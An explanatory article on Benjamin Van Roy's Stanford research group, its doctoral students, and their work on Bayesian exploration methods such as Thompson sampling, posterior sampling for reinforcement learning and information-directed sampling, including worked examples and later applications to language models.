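# Benjamin Van Roy's students and their influence on Bayesian reinforcement learning

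## Van Roy's research group and the exploration problem it worked on

Benjamin Van Roy is a professor at Stanford University who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. Since about 2012, he and a succession of doctoral students have worked mostly on exploration, which means choosing an action partly to learn from its outcome. An agent that always takes the action with the best record so far may never discover a better one, but an agent that keeps trying every action loses reward on those it could safely drop. The group takes a Bayesian approach, in which the agent maintains a probability distribution over the environments it might be in and uses it to decide what to try next.

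Researchers well beyond Stanford have adopted several of the resulting methods. In 2013 Ian Osband, Daniel Russo and Van Roy analysed posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), in which the agent draws an environment at random and acts for a while as if it were the real one. A year later Russo and Van Roy published information-directed sampling, which weighs the reward an action is expected to lose against the information it is expected to provide. In the 2020s members of the group applied both ideas to training language models on human preferences.

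### From dynamic programming to exploration

According to the biography on his Stanford site, Van Roy earned all three of his degrees at MIT, where John Tsitsiklis advised his doctorate, and has taught at Stanford since 1998. He holds appointments in electrical engineering and in management science. He has also worked in business, on the founding team of the software company Unica, in an early quantitative trading group at Morgan Stanley, and as a co-founder of the satellite-positioning firm Enuvis. Later he founded the Efficient Agent Team at DeepMind, the company's first research team in the United States, to build reinforcement learning systems that learn from little data. Van Roy writes that Google products use this technology to adapt language models to human feedback, though he doesn't name the products.

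Van Roy's early research was on approximate dynamic programming. Dynamic programming solves a decision problem by computing the value function, which gives the reward that the best course of action would collect from each possible situation onward. Real systems have too many situations to tabulate, so the approximate version fits a simpler formula to the value function, and the theorist tries to bound how much worse the result is. In 1997, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analysed one fitting method, temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate toward the reward just received plus the estimate for the next situation. Daniela de Farias, who finished her doctorate in 2002, worked on another method, which uses linear programming. Other early students wrote on product pricing, portfolio management and the economics of industries with many firms.

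Judging by the titles in his *Publications*, Van Roy's research shifted to exploration around 2013. The entries for 2012 include papers on portfolio auctions, a trading problem and, with his student Zheng Wen, oil production, but only one paper on efficient reinforcement learning in linear systems. Three of the four entries for 2013 are about exploration, and Wen, Russo and Osband each co-wrote at least one of them. In 2014, four of the five entries are about exploration. Van Roy's students also began organising the Stanford Reinforcement Learning Forum, a series of talks, in 2012.

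Van Roy's group had already studied exploration in commercial problems before 2012. In 2010 Vivek Farias and Van Roy published a paper on a seller who sets prices while still learning how the market responds, starting from a prior (a probability distribution that represents what the seller knows at the outset). Beomsoo Park, who graduated in 2012, studied a trader who has to learn how far his own orders move the price. Around 2012, the group moved away from applications and began to study exploration itself. Van Roy's reasoning, given in *Research*, is that to learn from little data, an agent has to represent what it does not know about its environment as well as what it does.

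### The students and the co-authors

Van Roy's *Students* listed 26 former doctoral students and four current ones in February 2026. Eight of them are relevant here. Such lists go out of date because people in this field often change employers, but for most of the eight there are more direct sources to check the list against.

Osband has moved the most. The online staff directory The Org, in its entry *Ian Osband*, lists him at DeepMind from June 2015 to July 2023 and at OpenAI from that September. He has since returned to Google DeepMind. Its March 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Science of Post-Training and Reinforcement Learning*, offered a position working closely with him, and *Planning to Learn* (Osband, 2026), from October, gives Google DeepMind as his affiliation. That paper is about training classifiers, not exploration, but the thinking resembles that of his exploration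 work. Osband treats training as a budget and values each update partly by how much learning is still to come.

Xiuyuan Lu and Vikranth Dwaracherla are also at Google DeepMind. Both co-wrote the Efficient Agent Team's March 2026 report, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). Wen co-wrote it too, but Van Roy lists Wen at OpenAI. A byline often records where somebody did the work rather than where they are when it is published, so OpenAI is probably right, but it isn't certain. Van Roy's list is the only evidence that Shi Dong is at xAI.

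The academics' positions are easier to establish. Russo has been at Columbia Business School since 2017, after a year each at Microsoft Research and Northwestern, and also works with Spotify on audio recommendations. His curriculum vitae (Russo, 2023) lists him as a named associate professor. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) lists Dilip Arumugam in Princeton's computer science department. Xu was still a fifth-year doctoral student in early 2026.

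| Student | Doctorate | Dissertation, as Van Roy lists it | Latest post | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng Wen | 2014 | Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Value Function Generalization | OpenAI (probable) | Van Roy; the byline in Asghari and colleagues is Google DeepMind |
| Daniel Russo | 2015 | Efficient Learning and Experimentation in Sequential Optimization | Columbia Business School | Russo |
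| Ian Osband | 2016 | Deep Exploration via Value Function Randomization | Google DeepMind | Osband |
| Xiuyuan Lu | 2020 | Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning | Google DeepMind | Asghari and colleagues |
| Vikranth Dwaracherla | 2021 | Posterior Sampling for Efficient Reinforcement Learning | Google DeepMind | Asghari and colleagues |
| Shi Dong | 2022 | Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Agent States | xAI | Van Roy only |
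| Dilip Arumugam | 2024 | Deciding What to Learn in Complex Environments | Princeton University | Liu and colleagues |
| Wanqiao Xu | in progress | none yet | Stanford University | Xu |

Some of the group's frequent co-authors are missing from the table because they were never Van Roy's doctoral students. They include Seyed Mohammad Asghari and Botao Hao, who wrote *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) with Dwaracherla and Van Roy, and Morteza Ibrahimi, a co-author since the 2012 paper on linear systems. The distinction between students and other co-authors matters when assigning credit for the group's work. One or two students wrote each of the 2013 and 2014 papers with their adviser. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) has seven authors, and the four who had been Van Roy's students (Osband, Wen, Dwaracherla and Lu) had all graduated by the time it appeared. By then the group included both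 a university lab and a company team, with many of the same people in each.

### What the agent knows and what it loses

The simplest setting for exploration is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. An agent chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options. Each option pays out at random, at a rate the agent doesn't know, and the agent sees only the payout of the option it chose. Choosing which of two headlines to show each visitor to a website, while learning which works better, is a bandit problem.

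A Markov decision process adds a state, such as a position on a board or the stock in a warehouse. Each action brings a reward and moves the agent to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. An action that brings no immediate reward can therefore be worth taking for the state it leads to. This makes exploration much harder, because the agent may need to take many unrewarding steps to reach a state where it can learn something.

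Regret measures an agent's performance as the total reward lost by not taking the best action from the start. In a bandit problem where the best option succeeds at rate p\* and the option chosen on try t succeeds at rate p(t), the regret after T tries is the sum of p\* − p(t) over all T tries. If regret grows in proportion to T, the agent is still losing as much per try at the end as it did at the beginning. If it grows more slowly, for example like the square root of T, the average loss per try shrinks toward zero. Much of the theory in this field consists of proving upper limits on that growth.

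A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the environments it might face, and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior as data come in. Bayesian regret is regret averaged over those environments, weighted by their prior probability. It is often easier to bound than regret in the worst possible environment, but the bound is a weaker guarantee. An agent with low Bayesian regret can still do badly in an environment with low prior probability, and the real environment may be one of those if the designer chose the prior poorly.

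The posterior also separates two kinds of uncertainty that a single forecast combines. A sensible forecast for the next toss may be 50% heads both for a coin known to be fair and for a bent coin that nobody has tossed yet. More tosses of the fair coin won't improve the forecast, because the uncertainty lies in the toss itself (aleatoric uncertainty). The bent coin also involves epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data can remove, so a few dozen tosses will change the forecast. Only epistemic uncertainty gives an agent a reason to explore. Van Roy points out that an agent cannot distinguish the two kinds using a conventional neural network, which turns an input into one output. The group's later work on language models starts from that problem.

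### Thompson sampling

Most of what the group did builds on a rule that is much older than the group. William R. Thompson published it in 1933, in a paper whose title begins *On the Likelihood That One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, and other researchers rediscovered it several times over the following decades. In a bandit problem the agent does the following on each try:

1. Draw one possible success rate for each option at random from the posterior.
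2. Choose the option with the highest draw.
3. Observe the result and update the posterior.

It follows that the agent chooses each option with exactly the probability, given the data so far, that this option is the best one.

A small example shows how this differs from choosing the option with the better record. Suppose option A has succeeded in 6 of 10 tries and option B in 1 of 2. The prior is uniform, meaning that every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely before any data. After s successes and f failures, the posterior is Beta(s+1, f+1), which has mean (s+1)/(s+f+2). A's posterior is therefore Beta(7,5), with a mean of about 0.58, and B's is Beta(2,2), with a mean of 0.5.

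A greedy agent, which takes the option with the higher mean, picks A here. It keeps picking A as long as A's mean stays above one half, because B's mean can't change while B goes untried. Suppose the true success rates are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. A's mean will most likely settle near 0.6, and the agent will lose an average of 0.2 successes per try, or 200 over a thousand tries, without collecting the data on B that would correct its choice.

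Thompson sampling picks B whenever B's draw beats A's. If A's draw is a, then B's draw falls below it with probability 3a² − 2a³. Under Beta(7,5), the average of a² is 14/39 and the average of a³ is 3/13, so A's draw is higher with probability 14/13 − 6/13 = 8/13. B has the worse record, but two tries are so little evidence that B still has a 5/13 probability of being the better option, or about 38%, and the agent tries it that often.

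If the agent tries B and it succeeds, B's posterior becomes Beta(3,2) and the chance of picking B on the next try rises to 7/13, about 54%. If B fails, the chance drops to 3/13, about 23%. As results accumulate, the two posteriors narrow and overlap less, and even without a preset exploration schedule, the agent almost stops trying the worse option.

The rule never chooses an option that is certain not to be the best, even when trying it once would reveal which other option is best. Information-directed sampling came out of an attempt to do better in such cases.

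The main alternative to Thompson sampling is optimism. An optimistic agent computes an upper confidence bound for each option, roughly the highest success rate that is still plausible given the data, and picks the option with the highest bound. If the bound is the posterior mean plus two standard deviations, it is about 0.95 for B and 0.86 for A, so the optimistic agent is certain to pick B, while Thompson sampling picks it 38% of the time. Still, the two approaches are similar in that both focus on options that might turn out to be best. Russo and Van Roy used this similarity in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2014) to convert regret bounds that others had proved for optimistic agents into Bayesian regret bounds for Thompson sampling.

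## Posterior sampling in reinforcement learning: Osband, Russo and Wen

In a bandit problem each choice stands alone, so a Thompson sampling agent can draw a new hypothesis every time. In a Markov decision process an action also affects which state comes next, and the agent needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. Malcolm Strens adapted Thompson sampling to this setting in 2000, under the name Bayesian dynamic programming. The agent acts in episodes, which are runs of a fixed length, and for each one it does the following:

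1. Draw one complete environment, with its rewards and transition probabilities, from the posterior.
2. Compute the policy that would be best if that environment were the real one.
3. Follow that policy until the episode ends.
4. Update the posterior with everything observed along the way.

Strens presented posterior sampling mainly as a heuristic. In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013), Osband, Van Roy and Russo renamed it PSRL and proved a bound on its Bayesian regret. At the time, almost every algorithm with a comparable guarantee relied on optimism.

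### The 2013 bound

Suppose the environment has S states and A actions, each episode lasts τ steps, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. After T steps in total, the Bayesian regret of PSRL is at most a constant times

τS√(AT log(SAT)).

Ignoring the logarithm, this upper bound grows with the square root of T and linearly with S. The lower bounds known at the time grew only with the square root of S, so there was room for improvement in large environments.

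The proof relies on an observation that Russo and Van Roy had used for bandits. Given the data so far, the sampled environment and the real one have the same probability distribution, so the best achievable reward is the same in both on average. The agent has computed this reward for the sampled environment but doesn't know it for the real one. Replacing the unknown value with the computed one turns regret into the difference between what the chosen policy would earn in the sampled environment and what it earns in the real one. That difference depends on errors about the states and actions the agent encounters, and those errors shrink as the data accumulate.

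Osband and colleagues also compared PSRL with UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with a similar bound, on RiverSwim, a test problem with six states in a row. Swimming left always works and leads to a small reward, while swimming right, against the current, often fails but leads to a much larger one. Over 10,000 steps in episodes of 20, PSRL's regret was about 69 and UCRL2's about 1,260. On randomly generated environments with ten states and five actions, the relative gap was smaller, at roughly 10,400 against 59,200.

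The theorem doesn't explain results like these. For RiverSwim the formula gives about 58,000 before the constant is included, but an agent can't lose more than 10,000 in 10,000 steps if no reward exceeds 1. The bound describes how regret grows over very long runs, and the evidence for PSRL's speed in shorter ones is experimental. PSRL was also compared with a cautious algorithm, since UCRL2's confidence bounds allow for the worst plausible error in every state and action at once.

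A more serious objection is that although the bound holds for any prior, it holds only on average over the environments in that prior. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 1% to the family of environments that includes the real one. Average regret within that family could then be 100 times the overall average, because the other 99% might contribute almost nothing. Osband and colleagues proved that for any family with positive prior probability, regret still grows more slowly than any power of T with an exponent above one half, with a probability that approaches 1. PSRL can therefore overcome a poor prior given enough time. The guarantee does not apply if the prior rules out the real environment.

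### Why the agent keeps one sample for a whole episode

Osband, Van Roy and Wen used a chain of N states in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) to show why exploration has to stay consistent over many steps. In a simplified version, an agent starts at the left end and has N − 1 moves per episode, just enough to reach the right end. Each step right gives a tiny negative reward. There may be a large reward at the right end, which the agent believes has a probability of one half.

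Many agents explore by dithering, which means mixing random actions with those that currently look best. Until a dithering agent reaches the right end, it has received only penalties, so at best it moves left or right with equal probability. Its chance of making all N − 1 moves to the right is then 1/2^(N−1), so it needs 2^(N−1) episodes on average to reach the right end once. That is 524,288 episodes for N = 20 and more than 500 trillion for N = 50.

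A PSRL agent draws one of two hypotheses at the start of each episode. If it draws the one with the reward, it follows the best policy for that hypothesis, which is to go right all the way. This happens in half of all episodes, so the agent needs two episodes on average to reach the end, however long the chain is.

The advantage comes entirely from keeping the same sample throughout the episode. If the agent drew a new hypothesis before every move, each draw would again be 50–50, because the steps along the way provide no evidence about the right end. The first unlucky draw would turn the agent back, so it would need N − 1 lucky draws in a row, which takes the same 2^(N−1) episodes as dithering.

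Osband, Van Roy, Russo and Wen later called this kind of behaviour deep exploration, in which an agent takes several steps to learn something it can learn only at the end. They also showed in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) that an optimistic agent learns the best policy for their version of the chain within N episodes, so the example counts against dithering but doesn't favour PSRL over optimism. The example is also extreme, because the agent gets no sign of the reward along the way. Many practical tasks do provide such signs, which is probably one reason dithering has remained so common.

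Because the agent keeps the same sample throughout an episode, it doesn't use what it learns until the episode ends. Some tasks have no natural episodes. For those, Osband and colleagues borrowed a rule from UCRL2 and drew a new sample whenever the number of visits to some state–action pair had doubled.

### Doing without an exact posterior

PSRL has to maintain a posterior over whole environments and solve each environment it draws. Neither is practical when, for example, the states are images from a video game. Randomized value functions avoid both steps. The agent instead draws a value function, which estimates the total future reward that follows each action in each state. It does this by adding random noise to its past data and fitting the function to the noisy data. It then takes the action with the highest estimate in each state for the whole episode.

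Adding noise to data can be equivalent to drawing from a posterior, as the case of a single unknown number shows. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and three observations, each with normal noise of variance 1, add up to 6, then Bayes' rule gives a normal posterior with mean 6/4 = 1.5 and variance 1/4. Adding fresh noise of the same kind to each observation, drawing a fourth number from the prior, and averaging the four gives a normal result with mean 6/4 and variance 4/16 = 1/4, which is an exact draw from the posterior. The method is also exact for linear models with normal noise, provided that the actions were fixed in advance. For value functions it is an approximation, because an agent estimates the value of one state partly from its estimates for others.

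Fitting a neural network from scratch for every episode would take too long. Osband and Van Roy, with Charles Blundell and Alexander Pritzel of DeepMind, instead trained several value functions side by side in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016). The value functions share most of their layers, and each one learns from a different random selection of the data. The agent picks one at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. On most of the Atari games then used as a standard test, this agent learned faster than the ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) it was based on.

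If an agent has never received a reward, every random selection of its data contains only zero rewards, and all the networks in the ensemble may end up predicting zero everywhere, even in places the agent has never visited. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Osband, John Aslanides and Albin Cassirer paired each network with a second one whose random weights never change. Training adjusts only the first network, so that the sum of the two outputs fits the data. The ensemble's predictions then agree where there is plenty of data, and the fixed networks make them differ elsewhere, much as a prior would.

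Russo's 2019 paper on worst-case regret bounds for randomized value functions partly answers the objection about priors. Its bound holds in every environment with a finite number of states and actions and episodes of fixed length, not just on average over a prior. But the proof assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action, so it doesn't cover bootstrapped DQN or the other neural-network versions.

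### How large an ensemble has to be

Lu and Van Roy (2017), in *Ensemble Sampling*, studied ensembles in the simplest setting, the bandit problem. Their agent kept a fixed number of models. For each decision it picked one at random, took the action that was best under that model, and then updated every model with its own random noise. In one test the agent had 100 options whose average rewards came from a single artificial neuron. Ten models were enough to beat the best-tuned version of a dithering agent, and with 50 the regret was orders of magnitude lower. Ensemble sampling also did better on a two-layer network than dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random and is another way to approximate a posterior with little computation.

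Lu and Van Roy also stated a theorem that an ensemble growing only with the logarithm of T comes close to exact Thompson sampling in linear bandits, where each option's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features. In *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022), Qin, Wen and colleagues, including Lu and Van Roy, located a mistake in the final step of the proof. The proof compares ensemble sampling with the actions Thompson sampling would take, but it derives those actions from the data that ensemble sampling collected. Thompson sampling would have collected different data, so the total loss from those hypothetical actions isn't Thompson sampling's regret. By then, the error had carried over into at least one other paper.

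Qin and colleagues replaced the theorem with a two-part bound. The first part is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling, and the second measures how far the ensemble is from the true posterior. To keep the second part from dominating, the ensemble needs about KT/d models, where K is the number of options, T the number of decisions and d the number of features. With 100 options, 10 features and 10,000 decisions, that is 100,000 models, or ten for every decision. Janz and colleagues objected in *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) that a requirement like this "largely defeats the purpose of ensemble sampling".

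They proved that about d log T models suffice (92 in the same example, ignoring constants), but their regret bound was worse than Thompson sampling's by a factor of about d. Their *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) removed that factor. It also shows that regret can grow in proportion to T with d/2 models or fewer. Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, reduced the requirement to about d log d + d log log T models, or 45 in the example, by redrawing the noise whenever the data have changed substantially.

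The 2017 claim that a modest ensemble is enough turned out to be essentially right, and researchers outside the group did most of the work of proving it. But all these theorems concern linear bandits, where an agent can compute the exact posterior efficiently and doesn't need an ensemble. For neural networks, the evidence is still experimental.

### Language models that carry out the steps of PSRL

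After moving from Stanford to Princeton, Arumugam co-wrote *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* with Griffiths (2025), which replaces the posterior with a written summary of what the agent knows about its environment and how sure it is. One language model reads the summary and writes down a single plausible hypothesis, such as a candidate for the hidden word in the word-guessing game Wordle. A second chooses the actions that would be best if the hypothesis were true. A third revises the summary when the episode ends, and none of the three is prompted to explore.

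The agent incurred less regret than three other designs for language-model agents on two guessing tasks. One was Wordle, with six attempts per word, and the other was a combination lock with three different digits (720 possible codes) and eight attempts. In Wordle, the best of the other designs was not significantly better than the PSRL agent running on GPT-4o, even when it ran on DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

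Results on the classical problems were more mixed. In a bandit problem with one option that succeeds 60% of the time and four that succeed 40% of the time, the agent had lower regret over 100 tries than exact Thompson sampling. But this required setting the sampling model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 1.2. At 1 or below, the model often favoured the option with the most successes so far. An agent that stops exploring too early can also still look good over a run as short as 100 tries. On a version of RiverSwim with only three states, the agent failed with GPT-4o. With o1-mini it matched ordinary PSRL, but it made planning errors again on a longer river. Since a better model fixed the first failure, the second may be due more to the limits of 2024 models than to the method.

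The objection about priors came up again in a customer-service task. The PSRL agent had 20 turns to find the cause of a simulated customer's problem, starting from a list of possible causes that GPT-4o had written. Sometimes the real cause wasn't on the list, but even so, no rival did significantly better than the PSRL agent. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the list included the real cause, without marking it as the answer, the PSRL agent did far better than every rival.

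Other groups have borrowed PSRL's idea of committing to one sample without using the rest of the method. Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Driven Exploration*, apply it to robots that follow written instructions. Adding noise to a robot's movements mostly produces small variations on the same failure. Told to close a microwave, one simulated robot kept picking up a nearby mug. Changing the instruction to "push on the microwave door until it shuts", without changing the robot's network, made it sometimes succeed. A second model watches failed attempts and proposes new wordings, and the robot keeps each wording for a full attempt. On three tasks with real robots, this tripled the average success rate in under an hour. Jiang and colleagues present posterior sampling as an analogy, and their method does no explicit Bayesian inference.

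### Ensembles of policies

Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, stay closer to the original. Their method trains an ensemble of language models to explore, without a separate network that predicts rewards. It relies on a known property of a common way to train language models, in which the model earns reward for good responses and pays a penalty for drifting from its starting version. If π(a) is the trained model's probability of giving response a, π₀(a) the starting version's, and β the strength of the penalty, then the reward for which the trained model would be optimal is

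β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + a constant.

Each trained model therefore implies an estimate of the rewards, and disagreement within an ensemble of these models can serve as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. To make the members differ, Menet and colleagues give every response a random whole-number weight for each member. The weight is zero about 37% of the time, so that the response has no effect on that member's training. They credit the random weights to the Bootstrapped DQN paper, and they credit Lu and Van Roy with the practice of picking one member at random for each response.

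Sixteen separate language models would normally take sixteen times as much computing time and memory as one. The models in a POETS ensemble share nearly all their weights and differ only in small additions to the final layer, so an ensemble of 16 took 7.7% more time and 16.8% more memory than a single model with eight billion parameters. POETS found good solutions in fewer trials than GRPO, a standard single-model method, on tasks that included searches for stable proteins and for quantum circuits. It could also reuse old data that led GRPO to settle on poor solutions early.

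The comparison on 175 programming problems is less convincing, because GRPO ran with an extra fast-learning layer that it doesn't normally have. GRPO overfitted to the tests it trained on, while POETS did well on hidden tests too. The paper's regret bound applies to exact Thompson sampling with the same penalty, and Menet and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover POETS itself.

### Osband's work on policy gradients

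Osband's 2026 papers are attempts to learn more from the same data without using a posterior. They concern policy gradients, the family of methods behind GRPO. These methods make an action more likely when it earned more than expected and less likely when it earned less. Van Roy still has some part in this work as a reader of drafts, and Osband thanks him for detailed feedback in *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026).

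*Planning to Learn* shows that policy gradients can fail even when there is nothing to explore. Osband treats an image classifier as an agent that earns a reward of 1 for choosing the right label. Because the labels are known, the program can calculate the policy gradient exactly. On ImageNet photos, a network trained this way gave the correct label an average probability of 4.2%, compared with 62% for one trained with cross-entropy, the usual objective.

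The reason is that the two methods weight images differently. If the network gives the right label a probability p, the exact policy gradient weights that image by p(1 − p) and cross-entropy weights it by 1 − p. An image at p = 0.9 gets about nine times the weight of one at p = 0.01 under the policy gradient, and about a tenth under cross-entropy. The policy gradient therefore keeps training on images the network has nearly learned, while cross-entropy can waste effort late in training on images the network has little hope of learning. Osband devised a loss that starts out close to cross-entropy and moves toward the policy gradient as training nears its end. It reached 67.5%. The share of images for which the top guess was right rose by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points over cross-entropy, but by only about 0.6 when the learning rate fell during training, as is common practice. Switching from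 cross-entropy to the policy gradient near the end worked about as well in some tests.

An agent that sees only rewards can't use cross-entropy, because it is never told the right answer. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) brings the agent's updates closer to those of cross-entropy using a score called delight, which is the action's advantage (how much better than expected it turned out) multiplied by its surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave it). This gives more weight to unlikely successes and less to unlikely failures. On handwritten digits, with feedback only on whether each guess was right, the method closed about half the gap between the ordinary policy gradient and training with labels. In *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, 2026), the agent updates on only the 3% of samples with the most delight, and it still learned faster than with the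 ordinary policy gradient.

Delight fails when an unlikely action is a gamble. Suppose one slot machine always pays $1 and another pays $50 once in a hundred tries, for an average of 50 cents. If the agent plays the second machine 1% of the time and wins, the advantage is about 49 and the surprisal about 4.6, so the delight is roughly 225. The agent then learns to play the worse machine more. Osband points out that an agent can't distinguish a lucky draw from a real discovery using only a single reward and the action's probability. It has to keep track of the machine's earlier payouts, as a Bayesian agent does.

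## Information-directed sampling: Russo, Lu and Dong

Thompson sampling and PSRL take an action because it might be the best one, without calculating how much the agent would learn from the outcome. In 2014 Russo and Van Roy found a way to measure this. They first used it to explain why Thompson sampling works, and then to design information-directed sampling, which can do better.

### The information ratio

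The measure starts from the agent's uncertainty about which action is best. If action a has probability p(a) of being the best, the entropy is −Σ p(a) ln p(a). This is 0 when the agent knows the best action and ln K when K actions are equally likely to be the best. The information an action provides is the average amount by which its outcome will reduce the entropy. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014), the information ratio of a step is

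(expected regret of the step)² / (information about which action is best).

If the ratio is low, the agent loses a lot of reward only when it also learns a lot. A limit on total regret follows in three steps. Suppose the ratio never exceeds Γ, and let g(t) be the information gained at step t.

1. By the definition of the ratio, the expected regret at step t is at most √(Γ g(t)).
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of √g(t) over T steps is at most √T times the square root of the total information.
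3. On average, the total information can't exceed H, the entropy at the start.

The Bayesian regret over T steps is therefore at most √(ΓHT).

For Thompson sampling with K actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy proved that the ratio is at most K/2. With ten actions equally likely to be best, Γ is 5 and H is ln 10, or about 2.30. Over 10,000 steps, the regret is at most √(5 × 2.30 × 10,000), or about 339.

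Prior knowledge reduces H. If the agent starts out 90% sure that one action is best and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other nine, the limit drops from 339 to 165. Similarities between actions reduce Γ. The figure K/2 covers the worst case, in which trying one action provides no information about the others. In a linear bandit with d features, the ratio is at most d/2, so with 1,000 actions and 10 features it is at most 5 instead of 500.

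### Choosing the action with the lowest ratio

At each step, an agent using information-directed sampling (IDS) calculates the expected regret and information gain of every action, then chooses the action, or random mix of actions, with the lowest ratio. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) includes an example of why this can help, slightly simplified here. One of 100 actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing, and each is equally likely to be the rewarding one. An extra action gives no reward but reveals which of the 100 does.

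Since the revealing action can't be the best one, Thompson sampling tries the others one by one and wastes about 50 tries on average. Optimistic agents have the same problem. The ratios are very different, however:

| Choice | Expected regret | Information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing action | 1 | ln 100 ≈ 4.61 | 0.22 |
| One guess | 0.99 | 0.056 | 17.5 |

A guess provides little information because 99% of the time it rules out only one action. IDS takes the revealing action first, which forgoes one reward, and then always picks the winner. But it doesn't take the revealing action in every case. With three possible winners, guessing wastes one try on average, no more than the revealing action does, and IDS guesses. With four, guessing wastes one and a half, and IDS takes the revealing action.

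Russo and Van Roy also give a more practical example, in which a shop shows several products at once to a customer whose tastes it doesn't know. If it knew the customer's type, it would show only products for that type. Thompson sampling therefore always shows products for a single type, whereas IDS shows a variety. With ten products on display, IDS finds the customer's type up to ten times as fast as Thompson sampling.

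Sometimes an agent must choose randomly between actions to achieve the lowest ratio. Suppose one option is known to succeed 50% of the time, while another has a success rate of either 75%, with probability 20%, or 25%, with probability 80%. An agent that always picks the known option learns nothing, so it never has a reason to switch. The expected regret is 0.05 for the known option and 0.2 for the uncertain one, and the ratio is lowest when the agent picks the uncertain option with probability one third. Russo and Van Roy proved that IDS never needs to randomize between more than two actions.

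IDS also did well in simulations of ordinary bandit problems, which have no revealing actions. With ten options that either succeed or fail, its average regret over 1,000 steps was 18.0, compared with 28.1 for Thompson sampling and 22.8 for the best of the optimistic methods. The theory doesn't predict this advantage. Given the same posterior, the ratio for IDS is never higher than for Thompson sampling, so the same regret bounds apply to IDS, but Russo and Van Roy didn't prove tighter ones for these problems. The advantage was less consistent when rewards were normally distributed. A simplified version of IDS had a lower average regret than Thompson sampling (58 against 69), but in the worst 5% of runs its regret was at least 158, compared with 127 for Thompson sampling.

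### Why IDS is costly to compute

Thompson sampling needs only one draw from the posterior per decision, but IDS has to calculate how much information each option would provide. To do this, it works out how the agent's predictions would change if each of the other options turned out to be the best. With 70 options, Russo and Van Roy's program took about 0.19 seconds per decision, more than 6,000 times as long as Thompson sampling. That is fast enough for many uses but not for a busy website. In larger problems, the exact calculation may be impossible.

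The simplified version replaces information with a variance, which measures how much an option's expected reward depends on which option is best. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the information is at least twice this variance, so the limits of K/2 and d/2 still hold. In linear problems, the variance is easy to estimate from posterior samples. In the test with ten options that succeed or fail, the simplified version did as well as full IDS.

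But the variance measures only what the agent can learn from rewards. In the example with 100 actions, the revealing action always gives a reward of zero, so its variance is zero, and the simplified version would guess as Thompson sampling does. The approximation therefore loses the main advantage of IDS in the kind of problem that motivated it.

Even full IDS plans only one step ahead and does not account for how many steps remain. On the last step, it could give up reward to gain information, even though there is no time left to use it.

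### Learning less than everything

The bound √(ΓHT) is useless if identifying the best action takes an enormous amount of information. Russo and Van Roy studied an extreme case in *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017). Suppose there are infinitely many options, each with a fixed payout that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Some untried option is always better than the best one so far, so Thompson sampling never picks the same option twice and earns 0.5 per try on average. Their alternative, satisficing Thompson sampling, looks for an option that is good enough. If a payout of at least 0.95 is good enough, finding one takes 20 tries on average.

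Dong and Van Roy showed in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) that ordinary Thompson sampling can also have low regret without identifying the exact best action. For example, an agent might choose a direction on a circle and receive a reward equal to the cosine of the angle between its choice and an unknown best direction. With a million equally likely directions, the entropy is 13.8 nats, and it grows without limit as the directions become finer. But neighbouring directions give almost the same reward. If the circle has 63 sectors, each no wider than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), finding the sector that contains the best direction takes only ln 63, about 4.1 nats, and any direction in that sector loses at most 0.005 per step.

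The new bound replaces H with this smaller amount of information and adds the small loss per step. The algorithm doesn't change, because the sectors appear only in the proof. For linear bandits, the argument gives a nearly optimal bound even with infinitely many actions.

In 2019 Dong, Tengyu Ma and Van Roy studied logistic bandits, in which an S-shaped curve turns an action's score into its probability of success. Earlier regret bounds grew exponentially with the steepness of the curve. They proved a bound for Thompson sampling that doesn't depend on the steepness, provided that the set of possible actions is the same as the set of possible weights. The usual model of human choices in RLHF uses the same S-shaped curve.

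Lu worked on extending the theory to reinforcement learning. In *Information-Theoretic Confidence Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Lu and Van Roy related the uncertainty of each prediction to the information that the next observation would provide. This gave regret bounds for Thompson sampling and optimistic agents, and the bounds improve when the agent has more prior knowledge.

These bounds count information about the whole environment, much of which the agent may not need. Russo and Van Roy had already illustrated the danger of seeking such information with a shop that can display its whole catalogue, and so doesn't need to know how a customer ranks the products. An agent that tries to learn everything would still hide the customer's favourite to find out which product comes second.

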